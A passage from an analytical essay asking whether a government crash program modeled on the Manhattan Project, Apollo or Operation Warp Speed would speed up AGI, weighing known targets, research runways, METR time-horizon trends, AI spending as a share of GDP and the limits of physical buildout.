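Warp Speed probably saved little time on the first authorization. Pfizer's work was well advanced by July, and the company had other governments to sell to. The program might have saved two or three months if Pfizer would have hesitated without an American order, but it might also have saved nothing. The whole effort took 11 months, so Warp Speed made it at most about 1.3 times as fast.

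The program did more for mass supply. In March 2021 officials expected to have enough doses for all 265 million American adults by the end of May. If Moderna and Janssen had delivered nothing, and Pfizer had kept to its schedule of 200 million doses by the end of May and 300 million by the end of July and then continued at that rate, it would not have reached the necessary 530 million doses until mid-December, more than six months late. That delay is an upper limit, because Pfizer could have expanded further and would have had less competition for materials. The shortage would also have ended sooner because many adults never sought a vaccine.

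A milder estimate measures the delay from the date of the production contracts. Moderna got its main production contract in August and its trial results in November, so waiting for the results would have delayed it by about three months. If Moderna's and Janssen's doses had each come three months late and Pfizer's on time, there would have been enough for every adult about two months later than planned. The delay could have been longer, since new plants are slow to start. After Merck agreed in March 2021 to help make Janssen's vaccine, Merck's vial-filling plant took seven months to come online, and its plant for the active substance produced nothing that year.

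A reasonable estimate is that Warp Speed brought mass vaccination in the United States forward by two to six months. That made the effort 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast, counting from the publication of the virus's genome to the end of May 2021. The gain for the world was smaller because, without the federal orders, some of the doses that Americans received in early 2021 would have gone to people in other countries.

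## Does AGI have a known target?

When Roosevelt approved the full-scale bomb plants in December 1942, nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, but anyone would recognize an atomic explosion. A "known target" can mean a clear test of success, a known principle that makes success possible, or a list of subproblems that many teams can work on at once. A program can have one of these without the others. A director without a clear test can't tell which approach to drop, and new staff without a list of subproblems have little to do. Lacking a known principle is worse, because every approach may then fail for the same reason.

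| Program | Main funding began | Clear test of success | Known principle | Subproblems for many teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave radar | Autumn 1940 | For each device only | Yes | Yes |
| Manhattan Project | December 1942 | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Apollo | May 1961 | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Apollo is rated "mostly" for its subproblems because NASA took more than a year to choose a route to the Moon and could not hire a company to build the lander until it had chosen one. Warp Speed is rated "probably" for its principle because no one had licensed a human vaccine against a coronavirus before. Radar's rating depends heavily on the date, since the Americans had no magnetron before September 1940.

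In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that physicists had done the hard science for the bomb before 1942, that the technical problem was narrow, and that everyone on the project knew after the Trinity test that they had succeeded. They saw no comparable principles of intelligence and no agreement on how to recognize AGI. They somewhat overstate how settled the physics was, since the trouble with plutonium in 1944 came from a property of the nucleus that nobody had measured in time. The scores in the table may be generous for the same reason, since it is easy to call a principle known after it has worked.

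### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, tried to work out when AGI would become achievable with enough funding. They use "runway" for the stage at which researchers understand a problem well enough that a massively funded engineering effort could solve it in a few years. A state that recognized this stage might start a "sprint," which they envision as costing about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $80 billion for the United States in 2020. By comparison, the Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. A successful sprint would shorten the work from more than ten years to three and a half, like the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, like Apollo.

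Whether a sprint works depends on how easily people can divide the problem into parts and work on them simultaneously. Levin and Maas call this the problem's surface area. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of ideas from a few exceptional thinkers, each idea building on the last, so hiring thousands of researchers barely helps. Theoretical advances enlarge the surface area by breaking one unsolved problem into many engineering tasks.

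Suppose a technology needs nine years of theory, which money cannot speed up, and then three years of engineering, which a crash program can cut to nine months. If a government starts paying in year one, the whole project takes nine and three-quarter years instead of 12, a speedup of about 1.2. If it waits until the theory is complete, it still saves two and a quarter years, but the speedup measured from that point is 4. Crash programs that begin after the theory is finished therefore look so fast partly because the years of theory are left out of the measurement.

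Levin and Maas use nuclear physics in 1932 as an example of a field without a runway. Even if the American government had spent 4 percent or 40 percent of GDP on its military uses, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. James Chadwick identified the neutron only in 1932, and the discovery of fission was almost seven years away. Nobody had divided the problem into tasks such as isotope separation and metallurgy, so officials would not have known what to fund.

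Early funding probably would not have produced a bomb by 1935, but it might still have been useful. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without realizing. If a dozen well-funded laboratories had been repeating the experiment, one of them might have discovered fission years before Otto Hahn did. But a government paying for that work would have been funding basic research, with no idea that it could lead to a weapon.

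Levin and Maas describe three possibilities for AGI:

1. The runway lies ahead, because some basic ideas about intelligence are still missing.
2. The field is already on it, and larger versions of existing systems will be enough. In 2020 the leading example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3.
3. There is no runway. One last idea, cheap to carry out, suddenly makes existing systems general, and huge budgets never become useful.

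They thought the first most likely. Six years later, it is still hard to say whether they were right. Companies got much better models by adding computing power, as the second possibility implies. But the companies also added methods that GPT-3 lacked, such as the one behind OpenAI's o1, which uses more computation to answer each question. A government that had spent $80 billion in 2021 on a gigantic GPT-3 would have missed at least that method.

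Levin and Maas give the third possibility little weight because comparable achievements, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project, all required large-scale engineering. But every item on their list is a megaproject, so the list excludes discoveries such as X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen found in 1895 using equipment that many laboratories already had.

They also propose six signals that a runway is near. Late 2026 gives a mixed reading.

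| Signal | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A list of subproblems that together would produce AGI | Partial, and better for AI research than for AGI |
| A known relation between resources and results | Good for some measures, none for AGI itself |
| Progress that depends on equipment more than on rare talent | Strong |
| Several approaches to try at once | Present, since companies follow different ones |
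| Fast feedback | Fast where a computer can check the answer, slow elsewhere |
| Companies and governments acting as if the runway is near | Strong for companies, weaker for governments |

The different approaches are an advantage only if a government keeps them. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a response to the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project, notes that the leading companies have distinct technical approaches and asks who would choose among them. Groves avoided this choice by building plants for rival methods. A government could do the same by funding several companies, but not if it put all the country's chips into one training run, as in Berg and Ho's calculation.

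### What investment reveals

In 2020 Levin and Maas inferred, largely from spending, that no AI laboratory could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. No laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas reasoned that one of those companies would have paid for the work if any laboratory could have made such a case. They also saw no sign of a secret government project.

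By the same test, the field is on the runway now. Private spending on AI hardware in 2026 has gone well beyond the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected. Even that projection was nearly three times the cost of the sprint Levin and Maas imagined, which they had assumed only a few wealthy states could afford.

Because companies can make money from models that fall short of AGI, heavy investment is weaker evidence that the route to AGI is known than it would be if only AGI were profitable. Suppose an observer thinks the route is equally likely to be known or unknown, and that heavy investment is 90 percent likely if it is known. If AI earned nothing until AGI arrived, heavy investment might be only 10 percent likely without a known route. Seeing the investment should then raise the observer's confidence in a known route from 50 to 90 percent. If useful products make heavy investment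 60 percent likely even without a known route, confidence should rise only to 60 percent.

The companies' decisions are also not independent. An executive who doubts that AGI is close may still spend heavily in case a competitor is right, so chip purchases by five companies do not amount to five separate judgments about the science. The spending is good evidence that the companies know how to turn more computing power into better models that people will pay for, but much weaker evidence that they know what else is needed to reach AGI.

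### The crash programs people leave out

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing inspired a crash effort against cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* recounts that in January 1971 President Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" to be turned to the disease. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the campaign owed much to Mary Lasker, a lobbyist for medical research. In December 1969, a committee she founded ran newspaper advertisements telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. They cited Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed that only will, money and planning were missing. Lasker also wanted a separate cancer agency modeled on NASA, but Congress compromised by giving the National Cancer Institute more independence.

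Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, thought an all-out effort to cure cancer would be like attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity," because biologists did not yet understand the disease's basic mechanisms. They could still test possible treatments. By 1957 almost half of the National Cancer Institute's budget was already going into screening thousands of chemicals, and by the 1980s scientists had found about 30 useful drugs, especially for children. Trying many approaches in parallel can therefore produce useful results without a known principle, though in this case it did not produce the promised cure.

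Brennan, Federico and Dyer (2010) write in *The war on cancer* that Nixon's deadline for a cure was 1976. They calculate that after 39 years and more than $100 billion, the age-adjusted adult death rate from cancer had fallen by less than 5 percent, compared with 64 percent for heart disease. The starting date is doubtful, because Scientific American's *Sorry, But So Far War on Cancer Has Been a Bust* gives nearly the same two figures but counts from 1950. It adds that the cancer death rate rose for two decades after Nixon's declaration before it began to fall. In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar called the effort "a qualified failure," and the University of Chicago Chronicle (1997) reports that he saw little reason to change his mind 11 years later.

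The later record is better. Death rates from all cancers fell by 27 percent between 1971 and 2019, according to *The role of aging in cancer*. In January 2026 the American Cancer Society announced that five-year survival had reached 70 percent, as *Recent survival trends in the most fatal cancers in the Nordic countries* (Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026) notes. The death rate is the safer measure, because survival rates can rise simply because doctors find tumors earlier. The research also taught biologists a great deal, and some of its methods helped in finding treatments for Covid-19, according to *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* Still, cutting the death rate by about a quarter in half a century falls far short of finding a cure in five years.

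Two other disappointing programs concerned AI itself. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason logically and converse in ordinary language. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Strategic Computing Initiative the next year, partly in response. Levin and Maas describe the initiative as pursuing what people would now call AGI. Its planned demonstrations were more modest: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

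| Program | Goal | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War on cancer | A cure by 1976 | $1.59 billion for the first three years | No general cure; death rates fell from the 1990s |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason and converse | About $400 million over ten years | Working parallel computers, few commercial uses |
| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence for military use | About $100 million a year, 1983–1993 | Useful computing research, no general machine intelligence |

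Both computing programs had detailed plans that divided the work among many teams. Their planners expected much from software that applied explicit rules of reasoning, but the leading systems of 2026 learn mostly from data. A list of subproblems helps little if solving them all would not solve the main problem. Levin and Maas think DARPA simply misjudged how close it was to its goal.

None of these programs was on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, so an advocate of mobilization could fairly object that their failures don't prove that huge budgets don't work. The cancer money came to about 0.04 percent of American GDP a year, a tenth of the peak share for the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and the National Library of Medicine calls it "hardly lavish." DARPA's program came to about 0.002 percent. However, nobody has shown that ten times the money would have given cancer researchers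 the knowledge of biology they lacked in 1971, and the federal government kept funding their work for decades.

Leaving such programs out inflates the expected saving. By the midpoints of the ranges estimated earlier, crash methods saved about two years on the bomb, two on a major radar, five on Apollo and four months on mass vaccination, an average of two years and four months. If the three disappointing programs saved nothing toward their stated goals, the average for all seven falls to one year and four months. These seven were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a fair sample either, and the lower average shows only that the first is too high, not by how much.

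Levin and Maas imagine ten AGI sprints, nine of them premature and one successful. If the successful sprint saved 28 months, the average saving across all ten would be 2.8 months. They take this scenario seriously because a single success could upset the balance of power. That is a reasonable concern for people who study risk, but a government deciding whether to pay for a sprint would care more about the average saving.

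Premature efforts can also do harm. The National Library of Medicine concludes that Lasker lost political influence and contributed to public skepticism about medical science by promising to conquer cancer within years.

The average matters less if officials can tell in advance which kind of program they have. Spiegelman did identify the missing principle in time, but Farber was a credible scientist too. He had produced remissions in children with acute leukemia, and he extrapolated from the cancers that responded to treatment, though many others did not.

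### Rival definitions of success

According to Martin and Halina, a former DARPA program director thought in 2018 that building an AI system as competent as a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a Manhattan Project to build systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task."

Current definitions are closer together but still differ. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects one within two to three years. Shane Legg, his co-founder, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November he gave a 65 percent chance that it would exist before 2028, according to Digg. The two men's dates differ partly because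 their definitions do. A government that hired Google DeepMind to build AGI might receive a system that met Legg's definition but not Hassabis's, and certainly not the commission's.

People have already claimed that AGI has been achieved, without settling the question. 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese technology report, mentions in passing that GPT-6 Astra was billed at release as having achieved AGI. Weeks later Hassabis was still predicting when AGI would arrive, whereas nobody kept forecasting the first atomic bomb after the Trinity test.

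Hassabis has proposed something closer to a Trinity test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. A success would be hard to dismiss, but a failure would be less informative because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model, and almost no human would pass either.

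Some people would add to any of these definitions that the system must reliably do what its builders intend, which researchers call alignment. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and 40 of the world's best AI scientists. It concludes that such a project would probably fail within a few years if it began with what was known when the post was written, because the field had no roadmap for building aligned AGI. The post predates the latest models, but a government that wanted safe AGI would still need a test for safety as well as for ability.

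### Measuring the distance

A commenter on the same post calculates the wait for the uranium bomb from two unknown numbers, dividing the amount of uranium-235 it needed by the rate at which plants could separate it. In 1942, estimates of the amount varied tenfold, so the wait could have been anywhere from about one year to ten. This leaves out engineering trouble at the plants, but it shows how a known principle can let people estimate a range of dates even when the quantities are uncertain, and nobody has an equivalent pair of numbers for AGI.

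The closest thing AGI has to a known target is a level of the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, about 22 months later, in autumn 2028.

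A trend this regular is strong evidence that developers know how to improve their models, at least on this kind of work. But no particular time horizon counts as AGI. In January, METR (2026) also warned against treating the measure as precise. Its estimate for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. A time horizon also reflects how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

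Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier than 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time the task length doubled. The finding undermines comparisons with the earliest models more than the recent trend, though it can't show what happens on tasks longer than those tested.

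The type of task matters more for AGI than its length. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Some of METR's new tests required judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

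Company data suggest that ordinary work is harder for models than benchmarks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam attributes the gap to the way people build benchmarks, which favors clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

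The 80 percent standard probably exaggerates the gap. If 15 percent of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, a model that completes 90 percent of the rest succeeds only 76.5 percent of the time overall and misses the standard even on very short tasks. At around 50 percent success, the gap is smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That task length is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the mix of models and tasks differs. The completion rate was 23 percent in March, so performance on messy work is improving quickly too.

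Together these results support a known principle for tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, developers are relying on ability gained from the checkable ones to carry over. It has to some extent, since the same models now do a good deal of ordinary research work, but nobody knows how far that will go. Farber faced much the same uncertainty about childhood leukemia.

### A narrower target

A defender of the precedents can replace AGI as the target with the automation of AI research. If machines could do that research as well as the best people, they could look for whatever ideas AGI still needs. OpenAI has adopted such a target. It announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

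This target comes with a better list of subproblems. OpenAI reports its results by type of work, so a manager with more money can see where to spend it. In October, its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. None of the measures of AGI is broken down this way.

The test of success is still unclear. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company will ever face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would choose. OpenAI itself judged that it had reached its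 "intern" milestone.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard the inference is, even with access to a company's records. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. METR investigated and estimated that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed." But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A government with the power to demand that evidence would still have faced this ambiguity.

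The narrower target, automating AI research, still includes the hardest part of the broader one, which is judgment. Researchers have to choose which questions to pursue and decide whether a result means anything, often long before they can check. Designing a good evaluation takes this kind of judgment, and the models failed at it. If judgment improves along with everything else, automating AI research may well be enough to reach AGI without anyone specifying it in advance. If it doesn't, a crash program will produce many fast assistants that still need people to tell them what to try.

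A government crash program would save less time the more believable its target becomes. If OpenAI is on schedule to reach its goal in March 2028, it has 15 months left. A crash program starting now and working 1.5 times as fast, close to the estimate for Apollo, would save five months. It would save more if the goal is ten years away, but that would most likely mean that something important is still missing, and a crash program can't count on finding it.

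## Does frontier AI lack private funding?

The government could quickly multiply spending on the bomb and the Moon landing because nobody else was paying much for them. AI companies now spend far more than either program did, so the same amount of public money would increase total spending by a much smaller percentage.

Private money was scarce in the precedents for different reasons. A company could not lawfully sell an atomic bomb to anyone but a government, so it had no market in which to earn back the $2 billion cost. A Moon landing brought in no revenue, and its contractors profited only because NASA paid them. Only the armed forces bought gun-aiming radar. Vaccine makers had plenty of customers and were short of money only when building factories before the trial results. Warp Speed's purchase orders made that risk easier to accept.

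AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and competition gives them a reason to spend ahead of their sales. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a survey of how companies are paying for data centers, cites research suggesting that competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment even when the outcome is very uncertain. A company that fears coming second will pay extra for speed, much as a country at war does. Competition therefore already creates some of the urgency that a crash program would bring.

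### Spending on one scale

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 percent of American GDP in a year. The higher figures for Apollo count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service lists $3.0 billion for Apollo in fiscal year 1966 out of $4.5 billion for the whole agency, which would put NASA at about 0.6 percent of GDP. NASA's budget peaked a year earlier at $5.25 billion, which was 0.7 percent or slightly more. Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent, and the remaining difference is probably due to rounding and which NASA total they chose.

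The most quoted figures for AI are the companies' plans for capital spending, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Together that is about $740 billion, or 2.2 percent of an American GDP of roughly $34 trillion. But the total includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, as well as spending on data centers in other countries.

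A rough estimate can adjust for both. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, these four companies and Oracle spent about $97 billion in 2020, before the boom, and will spend more than $800 billion in 2026. If their ordinary spending had grown by 15 percent a year since 2020, it would now be about $224 billion, or 28 percent of the total. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of such companies' spending is in the United States. Subtracting 28 percent from the $740 billion and taking 70 percent of the remainder gives about $370 billion for AI in the United States, or 1.1 percent of GDP.

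The 15 percent is only an assumption, but national statistics suggest a similar figure. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) compares American spending on data centers and computing equipment with its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded the trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and Furman expects the gap to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year.

| Effort | Share of American GDP in a year |
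| --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, peak | 0.4% |
| Apollo alone, peak | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, peak | 0.6–0.8% |
| AI buildout in the United States, third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |
| Four companies' capital spending worldwide, 2026 | 2.2% |
| All American spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment, 2026 | 2.5% |
| Projected American AI buildout, average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

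Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, in the last row, would make the AI buildout larger relative to the economy than the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

Even the narrowest AI figure in the table is three times the Manhattan Project's peak, but much of the AI money pays for chips used to answer customers' questions, while all of the Manhattan Project's money went toward a bomb. Spending on developing better models would match the project's peak if it made up 31 percent of the AI figure. Dean's forecast for the leading company of 2027 implies a higher share, but the AI figure also includes cloud providers that mostly serve other businesses, so the industry average is probably lower. Although no investor offered comparable funding for a bomb in 1942, private spending on developing AI may now be about as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan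 Project was.

### What another Manhattan Project would add

When Levin and Maas wrote about AGI sprints in 2020, frontier AI looked short of money. By one estimate they cite, the computing power for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $12 million, less, they point out, than the price of the missiles on one fully loaded F-35 fighter plus its pilot's helmet. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion over several years. A government spending $80 billion a year, then 0.4 percent of GDP, could have multiplied that budget by at least 80.

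In 2026, 0.4 percent of GDP is about $134 billion. Each of the four companies plans to spend more than that. Adding $134 billion to their combined $740 billion would raise the total by 18 percent.

The formula used earlier for pooled compute, *t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*), converts this extra money into time gained. If 18 percent more money bought every company 18 percent more compute, *m* would be 1.18. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so the gain would be about six weeks. The world's total stock of AI chips grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which would make the gain about ten weeks.

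A government could get more by giving all the money to one developer. If a company that would otherwise spend $145 billion received another $134 billion, and its compute rose in proportion, it would move ahead by about six months. Berg and Ho expect a larger gain, about a year, from merging the companies' existing computers, which requires hardly any new chips.

These estimates assume constant prices, but prices would probably rise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study for the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that demand from data centers had already pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. If 18 percent more spending raised prices by 10 percent, buyers would get only 7 percent more equipment, and the six weeks would shrink to less than three. Construction capacity may also be limited. According to Furman, American spending on nonresidential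 construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Some of that decline may have other causes, but it suggests that builders have already moved a good deal of labor and material into AI.

### Ten times as much

Levin and Maas roughly defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. They thought such an effort would be "beyond the means of the private sector."

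Ten times $740 billion is $7.4 trillion a year, which is 22 percent of American GDP and more than seven times the country's defense spending. American military spending in the Second World War peaked at nearly 40 percent of GDP, so a tenfold AI program would take more than half that share. A hundredfold program would cost $74 trillion a year, more than twice American GDP.

This is arguably an unfair reading of Levin and Maas, since "existing projects" could mean one company's effort instead of the whole industry's. Ten times Amazon's planned spending is $2.2 trillion, or 6.5 percent of GDP. If the government took over the four companies' spending and SpaceX's, which Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at up to $88 billion, it would have $828 billion. To reach $2.2 trillion, it would have to add about $1.4 trillion a year. That is 4 percent of GDP and more than the defense budget, but a frightened country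 could pay it for a few years.

The government might not find enough AI equipment to buy. The United States converted its own factories to war production in the 1940s, but in 2026 it imports most of its AI equipment, including about 90 percent of the computers by Furman's estimate. If the government multiplied its orders, it would be bidding for the output of foreign chip plants that cannot increase production tenfold in a year, and much of its money would go into higher prices.

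The definition worked in 2020 because AI projects were so small that a program ten times larger than any of them could still cost less than Apollo. Six years of private investment have made that impossible, and spending is still growing. Some banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

### If investors retreat

An advocate of mobilization can answer that private money may not last. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Worry about this spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion in one day in October.

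The companies have therefore turned to outside money, including leases, joint ventures and private loans. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements put more debt on the data centers themselves and make it harder to see who would bear the losses. The arrangements depend on a few tenants, and the equipment may be out of date before the loans are repaid. Many AI developers also rely on the credit of the large cloud companies for their computing power, so trouble at one cloud company could quickly affect the developers who rent from it.

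The research firm Gartner estimates that data centers need to earn $8.5 trillion through 2030 to pay for themselves but will earn at most $3.6 trillion (Hong 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). The gap is about $1 trillion a year over five years. The forecast could easily be too pessimistic, since AI companies' revenues have recently tripled each year. A case study of Anthropic, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. But *AI in 2030*, which forecasts that current trends will continue, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

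If private investors retreated, *T*₀, the time that AGI would take without a crash program, would lengthen, and a state program could save more time. Suppose investors pulled back and the total computing power of the world's AI chips grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. A fivefold increase would then take almost four years instead of a little under two. A government that kept growth at the old rate would reach that level of compute about two years sooner, even though charts of AI progress would show no acceleration.

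If the four companies cut their planned spending in half, a public rescue would have to replace $370 billion a year. That is 1.1 percent of GDP, almost three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Companies that expected a rescue might also borrow more recklessly beforehand, or cut their own spending sooner once public money was available.

Whether public funding would help after investors leave depends largely on why they left. If interest rates rose or a large borrower failed while the models were still improving, public money could keep a productive effort going. If investors left because making models larger had stopped improving them, the government would be funding an approach that no longer worked. It would also have to work out which case it faced during a panic. The damage to the wider economy might be too small to force the government to act. In Furman's simulation, losing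 both the data center boom and the stock market gains that came with it reduces growth in the following year by about half a percentage point, which is far from a recession.

### What a state has besides money

The other reply is that AI companies need permission and priority, which only a government can provide, more than they need cash. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the equipment loses its value evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho assume for chips, then each month it waits for a grid connection wastes roughly $570 million. An official who approved the connection six months sooner would save the owner about $3.4 billion, at almost no cost to the treasury.

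A government can remove delays that its own rules cause by changing those rules. This requires neither a national project nor a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's, and it would help every company that builds data centers. An advocate of a national project could reasonably say that only a national emergency would persuade officials to change the rules.

Priority orders are likely to save less time now than they did in 1942. The Manhattan Project was a small customer that moved ahead of large ones, whereas AI companies are already among the largest buyers of advanced chips. A priority rating for all of them would leave them competing for the same output, and a rating for one would help it mainly at the expense of its rivals. The Defense Production Act also has little force over foreign factories, which make most of the equipment.

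Pooling is the strongest of these powers, because no company can order its competitors to hand over their computers. Its estimated benefit of about a year grows with private spending, since the state would be taking over what the companies had bought, so it doesn't depend on private money being scarce. An advocate who relies on pooling is therefore drawing an analogy to General Groves's authority rather than to Roosevelt's $2 billion.

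### When private firms must adopt the result

The state's role as customer also affected what counted as finishing a project. In *Technology policy and global warming*, the innovation economists Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) examined calls for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program against climate change. They agreed that governments should pay for new technology but thought both programs were the wrong model. Nelson had used the example of an imaginary fighter aircraft to argue for parallel prototypes, so he did not object to spending more for speed in the right setting.

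The agencies that ran the bomb and Moon programs never had to persuade anyone else to use the result. Cleaner energy will spread only if power companies, carmakers and farmers around the world choose it over equipment that already works. Early versions are usually expensive and unreliable, and they improve as people use them. Mowery and colleagues conclude that policy has to support this long process of adoption and improvement, which a single push toward one technical goal would neglect.

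They prefer the history of American computing as a model. From the 1940s to the 1960s, several military and civilian agencies paid for research without any one of them setting the strategy, so engineers could explore many designs. The armed forces also bought early computers and semiconductors at premium prices, which let new companies gain experience and lower their costs. Military buyers often required a second supplier for important parts, which spread knowledge between companies. Antitrust policy also limited the power of IBM and AT&T. As civilian sales grew, the military share of the market declined.

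Frontier AI in 2026 resembles the later part of that history. Civilian customers already pay for early versions of the technology, and several companies compete to improve them. The government can no longer have the influence it had as the main buyer of early semiconductors. If it merged the leading companies into one project, it would also give up the variety and competition that Mowery and colleagues credit for much of computing's success.

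Their argument applies only partly to AI, because it was about energy. They thought private investment in clean energy was too low because fossil fuel prices leave out the damage from emissions and because inventors capture little of the value of their work. Investors in AI clearly expect to capture a great deal. Public money might still do more good in research that rivals could freely copy, where companies have less reason to pay and a modest budget could be many times current funding.

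How much the adoption problem matters depends on why a government wants AGI. If it wants a richer economy, developing AGI sooner may gain little. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all in 2026, and a better model would still face the same organizational and budget constraints. If the government wants a military or intelligence tool, the state would be the customer, as it was for the atomic bomb. If it wants to automate AI research, the developer would be the first user of its own product, as NASA was with the Saturn V, so Apollo remains a fair model in that case.

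## How much of AI development is physical engineering?

About two-thirds of the work on the Manhattan Project was construction, which General Groves could speed up with money, priority orders and a willingness to build before testing was finished. AI companies build on an even larger scale, but a data center produces nothing until researchers train models in it, and they run experiments to decide what to train. Crash methods suit the construction much better than the research.

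| Activity | Do crash methods apply? | What sets the minimum duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Yes, but slowly | Years to build a plant, then months to make each batch |
| Power | Yes | Permits, grid connections and deliveries of heavy equipment |
| Data centers | Yes | Construction: about four months in an existing building, up to two years on bare land |
| Training runs | Partly | A long series of updates, each depending on the last |
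| Experiments | Partly | The wait for results that decide the next experiment |
| Research ideas | Hardly | Unknown |

These activities overlap. Companies order chips for buildings that don't exist yet, and researchers keep experimenting while the next site is under construction. This overlap makes it hard to tell which activity is delaying AGI at any moment, and speeding up the others would achieve little.

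### Buildings, chips and power

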